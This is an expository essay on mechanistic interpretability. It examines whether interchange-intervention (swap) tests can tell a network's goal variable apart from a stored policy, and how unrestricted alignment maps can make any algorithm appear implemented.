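# Goal Variables That Encode the Whole Policy

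## Goals, planners and the swap test for neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent, and some may represent a goal. For example, if a network steers a robot to whichever room the instructions name, one group of activations may store the room's name while the rest of the network works out the route. Researchers usually test such a claim by copying those activations from one run of the network into another and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should under the new goal. However, a variable that stores what to do in every situation also passes this test, and researchers disagree about whether limits on information, description length or computation can distinguish such a variable from a goal.

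A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. It describes only outward behaviour, so two networks that work very differently inside can have the same policy. A planner is a mechanism that turns a goal and a situation into an action, and the goal is the outcome those actions lead towards, such as standing on a particular square. A goal variable is the part of a network's internal state that someone claims holds the goal. Every network that acts has a policy, but it needn't have a goal variable or a planner, since training might have given it a separate response for each situation.

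### Why look for a goal inside a network

If a goal variable exists, people can read it before the network acts and overwrite it without retraining. They might also be able to predict behaviour in untested situations, which is probably the main attraction for safety work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Nobody could have predicted which it would do from the training mazes alone.

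The team found eleven channels (small grids of activations) in the network that tracked the cheese. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a large positive value was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze. The team also replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels carry the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests they also carry a little other information. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit did, which means the team hadn't found all the relevant parts of the network.

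Later work has found cleaner separations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a network trained on random routes through Manhattan. It has an internal street map and a separate "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass to a chosen direction, the route followed it for 12 moves with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they removed it, the network kept making legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

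Language models show something similar. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) define a goal as a state that the system commits to before acting, that allows different means in different surroundings, and that lasts while the action runs. They gave a coding model a list of small tasks to program in order. Using activations from 122 of the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), they could identify the next task before the model had written any of it, with a score above 0.90 three tokens ahead. Transplanting the activations from that point into a program in another language made the model write the same operation there in about 87% of cases on average.

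Other researchers have studied how networks plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and stores its planned moves in identifiable channels. Editing those channels changes the network's next action.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that searching for goals inside a network assumes they are there in a form that researchers can read out. Goal-directed behaviour might instead arise from the interaction between a system and its surroundings, with no stored goal anywhere. This is a fair worry, and it's a reason to want a test that a network can fail.

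Watching a network's behaviour won't show which of two variables it uses if the two always vary together. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of digits in which the ink colour went along with the size of the number. The classifiers made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers departed from the shape-based labels in 26% of edits, exactly as often as colour-based labels would. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more data of the original kind can't remove this ambiguity, because the combinations that would resolve it never occur in that data, so researchers have to intervene.

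### How a swap works

The theory behind the test uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that sets its value from the values of other variables. The simplest kind of intervention defined in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Both a neural network, which has a huge number of variables, and a three-line program, which has very few, are causal models.

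The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables and interventions correspond to the network's. This means that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the small model.

Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which replace an internal variable's value in one run with its value from a run on a different input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes two activations, H1 and H2, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The small model,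 usually called the high-level model, has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are 1. The claim to test is that H1 has the same causal role as V1.

The base run uses the input (0, 1). It gives H1 = −0.34 and H2 = 0.94, for a total of −1.2 and the answer "false", which is correct. The source run uses (1, 1) and gives H1 = 0.60. The swap reruns the base input with H1 held at 0.60. In the high-level model, taking V1 from the source and V2 from the base makes both true, so the answer should be "true". But the network's total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and it answers "false".

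So the claim about H1 is wrong, even though the network gets all four possible inputs right. The failure would be easy to miss, because swapping H1 fails on only this one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs.

This happens because the network's first layer rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, so H1 and H2 each contain some of both inputs. Rotating the activations back and then swapping the first of the new coordinates makes every prediction correct. A reversible function that re-expresses activations like this is called an alignment map. A second function, the value map, assigns a high-level value, such as "true", to a given part of the re-expressed activations. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors find suitable rotations automatically by adjusting the rotation until as many swaps as possible succeed. A rotation may not always be enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation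 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving around a grid non-linearly encodes rough cues to its own position and the goal's.

Few large networks match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers report a score. Write b for the base input, s for the source input, Z for the part of the re-expressed activations under test, and G for the high-level variable it supposedly matches. Let N be the network and H the high-level model. A swap succeeds when

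N(b, with Z set to its value on s) = H(b, with G set to its value on s).

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs (b, s) for which this holds. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar small network that is right on all four inputs but scores 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps across both variables fail.

The score can distinguish between models that behave identically. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, matched or mismatched. A high-level model that first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two results scored 100%. Another model, which stores only the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step, solves the task equally well but scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

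### A grid with 25 possible goals

This section's example includes a planner. An agent stands on one cell of a 5 by 5 grid, where (3, 1) is the cell in the third column from the left and the bottom row. Its five actions are up, down, left, right and stay. An instruction names any one of the 25 cells as the target. A layout specifies which of the 40 passages between neighbouring cells are blocked, and it must leave a route between every two cells. The situation consists of the agent's cell and the layout. A neural network receives the instruction and the situation and outputs an action.

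The high-level model is

action = planner(goal, situation),

where the goal is the target cell. The planner finds the shortest open routes from the agent's cell to the target and takes the first step. If equally short routes begin with different steps, it picks whichever comes first in the order up, down, left, right. On the target itself it stays. The goal depends on the instruction alone, and the walls enter only through the situation.

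Here is one swap, with the actions that the high-level model gives:

| Run | Agent's cell | Blocked passage | Goal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 3) | between (3, 3) and (3, 4) | (3, 1) | down |
| Source | (1, 5) | none | (3, 5) | right |
| Base with the source's goal | (3, 3) | between (3, 3) and (3, 4) | (3, 5) | left |

In the last row, the target is two cells above the agent, but the way up is blocked. The shortest detours take four steps. Some start with a step left and others with a step right, and left comes first in the fixed order.

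The test runs the network on the base and source inputs, copies the supposed goal variable from the source run into the base run, and records the resulting action. "Left" counts as a success. "Down" would suggest that the copied activations make no difference. "Right" would suggest that they carry the source run's action rather than its goal, and "up" that they changed the target but the network no longer took the wall into account. This pair of inputs makes a good test because each of the four possibilities produces a different action.

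Many pairs are much worse tests. If the source's target had been (3, 2), the right answer would have been "down" both before and after the swap, and a network that ignored the swap would have passed. With no passages blocked and with base and source inputs drawn at random, the swap leaves the predicted action unchanged in 313 cases out of 625, so activations with no influence would score about 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by focusing on pairs for which the swap does change the output. Readers therefore need to know which pairs were tested to interpret an accuracy figure. Testing every pair is seldom practical, because even a single layout has 625 inputs and therefore 390,625 ordered pairs.

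### What the score does not look at

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes the same kind of swap for a language model answering multiple-choice questions. In the base question, the correct option is second in a list labelled X, C, P, A. In the source question, it is fourth in a list labelled K, B, Q, D. If the swapped activations hold the position of the correct option, the model should answer A, a label that neither original run would have produced.

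They also observe that the accuracy score depends only on the high-level model's output after the intervention, not on how the model computed it, which matters a great deal for goals. In the grid, the search for short routes affects the score only through the resulting action. Any other high-level model that predicted the same actions under the same swaps would get the same score. The value map hardly matters either, because the network's side of the comparison copies activations without interpreting them, and the high-level side's goal is taken from the source instruction. Nobody has to specify which activations represent which cell.

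This problem has already misled researchers, or come close. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and their co-authors studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They tested for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and the accuracy was 100%. But when they looked inside the matching activations, they found that these split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The activations stored the words needed to work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The first test could not detect the difference because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

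The choice of alignment map leaves even more room. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map is unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that even a contrived match gives someone control over the network in principle. But they don't think it gives good predictions about new inputs, which is what people wanted from a goal variable.

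Suppose a network trained on the grid scores 100% on every pair and every layout. The swapped activations determine where the agent goes, just as a target cell would. A perfect score still leaves undecided whether those activations hold a target cell, with the route worked out elsewhere, or the whole policy, with nothing left to plan.

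## How a stored policy passes as a goal

Behaviour that depends on an instruction and a situation always splits into two steps. Write f(i, x) for the action that a network takes when it receives instruction i in situation x. If the instruction stays fixed while the situation varies, f gives an action for every situation, which makes it a policy. Call this policy π(i), so that

apply(π(i), x) = f(i, x).

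A program with the same behaviour could first turn the instruction into π(i) and then apply π(i) to the situation. Programmers call this currying, and it works for every function of two inputs. If we call π(i) the goal and the second step the planner, the program has the form action = planner(goal, situation), just like the high-level model for the grid. But this planner only looks up an answer that the goal already contains, so the goal is a relabelled policy.

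The same construction works for a vending machine. The instruction is the button someone presses, the situation is what's left on the shelves, and the "goal" is a list of what to drop in every possible situation.

### Why every swap succeeds

So far this only concerns behaviour. For the swap test to succeed, the network also needs a suitable site, meaning a group of activations (re-expressed by an alignment map if necessary) that meets two conditions:

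1. The site's value depends on the instruction and on nothing else. Write it z(i).
2. The instruction affects the action only through the site. The rest of the network therefore computes the action from z(i) and the situation, as some function r(z(i), x).

Suppose the base run has instruction i and situation x, and the source run has instruction j and situation y. Condition 1 means that the site has the value z(j) in the source run, whatever y is. Condition 2 means that copying this value into the base run gives the action r(z(j), x). The network takes the same action without any intervention when it receives instruction j in situation x, so the swap produces f(j, x).

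The relabelled model predicts the same action, because its goal takes the value π(j) from the source run and apply(π(j), x) equals f(j, x) by definition. This holds for every pair of runs, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. The model with a target cell and a route-finding planner also scores 100% if it correctly predicts the network's ordinary behaviour.

The argument doesn't depend on what the site contains. On the grid, the instruction enters the network as a separate input. The activations that first receive it meet both conditions, so they would score 100% before the network had done any computation.

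A perfect score rules out a site that holds only the source run's next action, but not one that holds the next action for every situation.

Trained networks often meet the two conditions only roughly. In the maze network, swapping the cheese-tracking channels sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, which violates condition 1. The language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is a more extreme case. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal in 7 by 7 grids, choosing cases where the best actions before and after the move did not overlap, and copied activations between the two versions. Copying at a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs, but copying at all layers at once did. A wider site meets condition 2 more easily but comes closer to containing the input itself,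 so meeting the condition tells us less.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses the site, either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model that adds two-digit numbers for a variable recording whether to carry a one. Using an alignment map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a variable that, when swapped, changed the tens digit as a carry should. But when they removed the variable's two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The map had apparently joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Models can compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't normally use the variable. In another model, they found a variable that seemed to make verbs plural when the subject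 was a woman, although English has no such rule.

Removing the site is a useful extra check, but it doesn't rule out a relabelled policy, because a network can send all of the instruction's influence through one site and still store a policy there.

### The same causal model under other names

In the target-cell model of the grid, the goal is a cell t and the action is planner(t, x). In the relabelled model, the goal is the whole policy that the planner would produce for t. Call that policy ρ(t). Setting the goal to t in one model and to ρ(t) in the other gives the same action in every situation, since

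apply(ρ(t), x) = planner(t, x).

If different targets give different policies, ρ is reversible, and the two models differ only in the labels they use for the goal's values. Different targets always give different policies on the grid, because the agent stays put only on its target, so the target is the one cell where the policy's action is "stay". The models have the same variables, the same dependencies between them and the same response to every intervention. No experiment that sets the instruction, the goal or the situation and records the action can distinguish them, and this includes swapping the goal variable.

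Causal abstraction allows renamings like this one. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues note that any reversible re-description of a model's variables preserves the effects of interventions, as long as we translate the interventions too.

Sometimes two goals, such as "stand on (1, 1)" and "get as close as possible to the bottom-left corner", give the same policy. The relabelled model then merges them into one value. This still doesn't help the test, because swapping one of these goals for the other never changes the action.

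The new names can also be cells instead of policies. Suppose the goal variable holds the target's mirror image, so that an instruction to go to (3, 5) sets it to (3, 1), and the planner heads for the mirror image of the variable's value. This model also passes every swap, so the score doesn't even establish which cell a value of the goal variable stands for. *PLOT* (2026), which describes a method for locating variables in networks, cautions that high accuracy supports a match only on the pairs tested.

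### Three arrangements on the grid

To see how much a network would have to store, take a single layout, with a wall between (3, 3) and (3, 4) and no other walls. A situation is then just the agent's cell. This is the policy for the target (3, 5):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | right | right | stay | left | left |
| Row 4 | up | up | up | up | up |
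| Row 3 | up | up | left | up | up |
| Row 2 | up | up | up | up | up |
| Row 1 | up | up | up | up | up |

The goal variable could hold this entire policy table. Each of the 25 entries is one of five actions, so the table takes 25 × log₂ 5, or about 58 bits. The planner only has to read the entry for the agent's cell. If the agent is on (3, 3) with some other target in the base run, copying in this table makes the agent go left, which is correct.

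This works only if both runs have the same layout. With no walls, the table for (3, 5) would have "up" at (3, 3), and copying it into the base run would send the agent into the wall. The site would then depend on the layout as well as the instruction, which would violate condition 1. To pass with varying layouts, the goal variable would need an action for every cell in every layout.

Alternatively, the goal variable could hold a policy index, a number from 1 to 25. That takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. The planner would store all 25 tables, which take about 1,451 bits for this one layout, and use the index to pick one.

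A target cell also has 25 possible values and takes 4.6 bits, so the index and the target cell could be the same pattern of activations. Examining the goal variable wouldn't reveal a problem, because the only difference is in the planner, which stores routes instead of finding them. A limit on the size of the goal variable might exclude the policy table, but it can't exclude the index.

Finally, the planner could ignore its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use such a planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to show how little a person's behaviour reveals about what the person wants. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function (a number for each action in each state) into a policy. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof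 uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. They also build reward functions out of policies, which is closer to putting a policy table in the goal variable.

A planner that ignores its goal needs only one table, which takes 58 bits for this layout. That is enough in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where there is only one policy to explain, but one fixed table can't reproduce the agent on the grid, which goes to different places under different instructions. The closest equivalent in an actual network would be a site with no effect on the action, with the instruction reaching the action by another route. Swapping the value at this site would change nothing, so the test would fail on every pair where the action should change. If the network had learned to go to the same cell whatever the instruction, there would be no such pairs, and the site would score 100%.

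### A case from language models

Language models often have something like this two-step structure. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a few worked examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a new item, such as "Corn". The examples are the instruction and the new item is the situation. The researchers proposed that the model first turns the examples into a single set of activations, called a task vector, and then applies it to the new item.

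To test this while meeting both conditions above, they computed the vector with a dummy item in place of the real one, so that it couldn't depend on the real item. They then inserted it into a run without examples, so that examples couldn't affect the answer by another route. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their usual accuracy. With neither examples nor vector, their accuracy was only 10–20%. In another experiment, they left examples of one task in the text and inserted the vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

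It's hard to say whether such a vector is a goal. Hendel and colleagues describe it as the parameter that picks out one function from a family, which sounds like a policy index. But the words closest to their vector for translating French into English included "English", which would fit a goal just as well. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a third account, in which an inserted vector works like a single representative example. Under all three accounts, the model should perform the task the vector came from. Telling them apart would require knowing how the model uses the vector, which Hendel and colleagues don't explain.

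### Why the difference matters

A sceptic could reply that a relabelled policy is harmless, because if both models predict every action correctly, people can use either one to find out what the network will do.

Geiger and colleagues accept much of this. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand. But researchers are hardly ever in that position. They see only a sample of the system's behaviour, they often want to predict what it will do after more training, and the task rarely has sharp boundaries. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example in which a high-level model is a valid abstraction over one range of inputs but makes a wrong prediction over a wider one.

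I think the sceptic is right that calling a target cell a policy changes nothing, but wrong about the networks. One network might compute routes while another looks them up in 25 stored tables, and the two work differently even if both score 100% in the layout above.

If a second wall is added between (2, 5) and (3, 5), for example, an agent on (2, 5) with the target (3, 5) should go down and around, which takes three steps. The route-finding network does this, but the other network still outputs "right", so its agent pushes against the new wall forever.

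The two networks also differ when someone wants a new target. If training had covered only 24 of the cells, the second network would have 24 tables, and no value of its policy index would lead to the missing cell. The other network has a route-finding planner, which needs only the target cell as input. An instruction naming the new cell might not set the goal variable correctly, but someone could try writing the cell into it directly.

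The effects of retraining are harder to predict. Suppose people retrain the agent to avoid column 2 wherever possible, but use only five of the targets. The change could carry over to the other 20 if one planner serves every target, but there is less reason to expect that if each target has its own table. This difference matters for safety because a correction that seems to have worked could be missing for most of the targets.

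Editing the goal variable shows the difference most clearly. Changing a target cell from (3, 5) to (3, 1) changes the action on all 25 cells so that they all lead to the new target, while changing one entry in a policy table changes the action on only one cell. If the entry for (2, 3) in the table above became "right", the agent would go back and forth between (2, 3) and (3, 3) forever. Of the about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible tables, only 25 are the planner's policies for a target in this layout.

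A swap copies a complete value from a real run, so it never tests values that don't occur in real runs. Values that researchers compose by hand are therefore a better test of what a variable holds. Mini and colleagues tried this by setting single activations in the maze network, which often then headed for the matching part of the maze. A variable that marks a place on a map would have this effect more plausibly than a stored list of actions, which probably wouldn't. Still, the edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, so something besides the marked place was also guiding the network.

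### Testing variables inside the planner

Researchers can also look for variables inside the planner. A route-finding planner might work out how many steps the target is from each neighbouring cell and then move to the cell with the smallest number. These numbers are D(up), D(down), D(left) and D(right).

In the original layout, with its single wall, an agent on (3, 3) with the target (3, 5) can't go up. Its other options are D(down) = 5, D(left) = 3 and D(right) = 3, and it goes left because left comes before right in the fixed order. If the target is (5, 1) instead, D(left) is 5 and the agent goes down. If we copy only D(left) from the second run into the first, D(right) becomes the smallest number, so the agent should go right, which it did in neither original run. A network that looks up finished actions has no such number to copy, so it should fail this test.

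The gain comes from making a more specific claim. In causal scrubbing, a related method, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that their hypothesis treats as equivalent. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a hypothesis with three separate steps is more specific than one that lumps them together, because it requires the network to contain three sets of activations with the right roles. The appendix also acknowledges that one can always replace a function with a lookup table, and that the method isn't meant to exclude such unenlightening descriptions.

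In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial examples whose true structure they knew. It couldn't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, if a hypothesis treats sorting a list as one step, passing the test doesn't show which sorting procedure the network uses. Breaking the procedure into separate steps can reveal a mismatch between the hypothesis and the network.

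However, a planner could pass the new test without searching, by storing the distance between every two cells and looking up D(left). Researchers could then test for variables inside the distance calculation, but each of those might come from a table too. A failure is also ambiguous, because a planner might find routes by a method that never computes these four numbers.

Even so, passing the test narrows down what the network could be storing. The layout has 300 pairs of cells, and the distances between them run from 1 to 8, so a table of distances takes 900 bits. That is well below the 1,451 bits for 25 separate policies, because the same table works for every target.

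## When the mapping from neurons to variables is unrestricted

In a relabelled policy, the complexity is in the goal variable or the planner. It can also be in the alignment map, the function that re-expresses a network's activations before researchers swap parts of them. If there is no limit on how complex this function can be, a network can pass the swap test for a variable it never computes.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit in their paper on computational explanation. The circuit performs the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes B1, whether the first pair matches, and B2, whether the second pair matches, then compares them. The circuit instead computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, which is already the final answer, and outputs D2. No part of the circuit records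 whether the second pair matches, and D1 has no effect on the output.

We can re-express D1 and D2 as B1 and B2, where B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 when they aren't. This is reversible, because D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. If only the second pair matches in the base run, D1 and D2 are both 0, so B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. In the source run the first pair matches, so the swap sets B1 to 1. Translating back gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, and the circuit outputs "yes", which matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. Every other swap of B1 or B2 works too. But the comparison of B1 with B2 happens in the translation back, which is part of the alignment map and not the circuit.

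A linear map, which can only rotate, stretch or shear the activations, couldn't do this. A linear swap changes the activations by an amount that depends only on the difference between the two runs. But here, changing D1 from 0 to 1 has to raise D2 if D2 is 0 and lower it if D2 is 1, even when the difference between the runs is the same.

### A theorem about every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that suitable maps exist for a very wide range of networks and algorithms. They make five assumptions:

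1. It is possible to number the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, and of images with a fixed number of pixels.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own neuron, variables come after the ones they depend on, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
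5. The network solves the task.

By the theorem, any algorithm that also solves the task has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on this network under some alignment map.

The team proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory because some language models may have words that they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

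The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The first two assumptions let us number the activation patterns that a layer takes on in ordinary runs. The alignment map then re-expresses pattern 17, for example, as a list of coordinates that all equal 17, so each coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. The value map, which converts a coordinate into a high-level value, can look up the input that produced pattern 17, run the algorithm on it and read off whichever variable we want.

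A swap then produces a mixed list, such as 42 in one coordinate and 17 in the others. No ordinary run gives this list, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. The numbers 42 and 17 determine the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that output. Slightly different activations give it too, so there is a continuum to choose from. There are no more mixed lists than whole numbers, so each can have its own activations and the map stays reversible. The spare neuron keeps the base run's number even if a swap replaces every variable in the layer.

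In effect, the alignment map contains the right answer to every possible swap, stored as activations that trigger that answer.

An unrestricted map undermines the test for variables inside the planner. A network that looks up finished actions should fail that test. But if the network meets the five assumptions, an unrestricted map can turn the mixed list into activations that produce the predicted action, so the network can pass. Making the hypothesis more specific helps only if the map is also restricted.

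### What learned maps can do

The theorem does not establish whether anyone could find such a map from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore ran the standard search for alignment maps, but with more flexible maps than that search normally uses.

Their first task, which they call hierarchical equality, was the one with two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. They tried three kinds of map: the identity map, which swaps individual neurons as they are; linear maps, restricted to rotations and reflections; and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations but still allow an exact translation back. They trained each learned map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

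The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps worked well in the early layers for the algorithm that checks both pairs and then compares the results, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. Someone using only linear maps would conclude that the network has variables for the two pairs early on and that they are harder to manipulate later. With reversible networks, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. So the more flexible map hid where a variable is, which is what researchers run these tests to find.

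The flexible maps also worked on untrained networks. With random weights, the best of five runs scored over 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, since they don't solve the task. When the source and base inputs are identical, a swap changes nothing, and the network gives its usual, often wrong, answer. But randomly drawn pairs are hardly ever identical, so this barely affects the score.

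The algorithm that stores just the first object was the only one that none of the three kinds of map fit well, scoring about 50% with each. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the network loses no information, and the team found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. The reversible network was probably too small. When it trained on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. In the first layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same pattern of matches were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for inputs with different patterns. The map would have had to separate these nearly identical activations to recover the first object. A low score with a flexible map may therefore only mean that the map wasn't flexible enough.

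Perhaps the most telling experiment used networks that the team had trained to implement a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair together with each outer pair, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks the middle pair by itself, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. When the network had learned the first algorithm, linear maps at the trained layer gave that algorithm a perfect score and the second one about 75%. When reversible networks were used as the maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same. Results were similar for networks trained on the second algorithm, where the wrong algorithm scored about 65% under linear maps and both scored perfectly under reversible networks.

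### The same problem in language models

Sutter and colleagues then used four language models from the Pythia family, which has saved copies from many points in training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The task was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the story, and outputs the other name.

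Only the two larger models learned the task. Before training, when the models' weights were random, reversible networks matched all four perfectly to the algorithm. After training, the match was somewhat worse for the two smaller models, but reversible networks could still align them with the algorithm even though they couldn't do the task.

The largest model began to get the task right around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect scores at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

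This suggests asking how simple a map can be and still produce a match, rather than whether a match exists. Training seems to make some variables available to simpler maps, which is at least consistent with the model having learned to use them. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even linear maps may have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The theory also doesn't specify how much accuracy should justify a more complex map. Researchers who train small networks to read information out of larger ones never resolved this problem either.

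### Rocks, programs and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers required only a mapping from the object's states to the program's states under which the steps match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this requirement is far too easy to meet. A rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of different physical states. We can pair the first with the first state of a program, the second with the second, and so on until the program ends. By this standard the rock has run the program, even though we did all the computing ourselves when we made the pairing.

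David Chalmers replied that a computation usually has several components, and that an object implementing it must have a separate part for each. The parts must also influence one another as the components do, even in circumstances that never arise. The pairing for the rock gives no reason to expect this. If one component of the program had been different, the program would have continued differently, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that change.

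Swap tests change one part and check whether the rest responds correctly, which is close to what Chalmers asked for. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that this isn't enough if the "parts" can be coordinates of any re-expression of the neurons' activity. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones, because it plausibly applies to all the causal accounts that philosophers had proposed in response to them.

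### Letting generalisation decide

Geiger and colleagues count even a contrived match as implementation, because of the control it gives, and mostly don't look for a stricter definition. They compare the theorem with proofs that any agent that succeeds at certain tasks must contain a model of its environment. Those proofs also show that some internal structure exists, without restricting how we may read it out.

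In their view, though, a true claim of implementation may explain very little if it doesn't help us predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she has an internal variable for whether the second pair matches, she should also be able to do it with pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. The arrows only need to set that variable, and the rest of the process works as before. The map in the theorem doesn't help us make such predictions. Someone could add new inputs to its list, but only if they already knew the network's activations and the algorithm's answer for those inputs.

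As evidence that better maps help, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. A model might learn to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and then be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Locating the relevant variables inside the model helped predict whether it would handle such variations correctly, including variations where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it had matched the new input to the procedure it already had. People hope that goal variables will offer this kind of advantage, although the example involves comparing numbers rather than pursuing goals.

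The Pythia experiments support the same view. In the main tests, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they could no longer align the untrained model, even with complex maps. The trained model still gave perfect scores with reversible networks and fairly high ones with linear maps. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which testing on new sentences alone had failed to do.

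Geiger and colleagues also write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That is consistent with the result for the algorithm that stores the first object, but most of the other maps were learnable, including ones for untrained models. Contrived matches are therefore a practical problem, and ordinary test data may not expose them.

It's also hard to say which new inputs should count. A comment on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that success on the tested inputs can't rule out failure on the next one without some assumption about what networks are like. For an agent on the grid, new starting cells, new walls and new targets are all reasonable tests, and a map could generalise to one kind but not the others.

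### Requiring a linear map

The most common assumption is that networks store variables linearly, so a rotation is enough to find them. Later layers can easily read information in this form, and a linear map has little capacity to store answers. Restricting the mapping in this way prevents the trick with the circuit above. In the experiment with three pairs, it also distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one.

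Models can fail a linear test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry variable in four-digit addition that learned both a rotation and how many coordinates to swap. On new problems, only 1.6% of swaps produced the right altered answer in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The models may still have a carry variable somewhere else or in a non-linear form.

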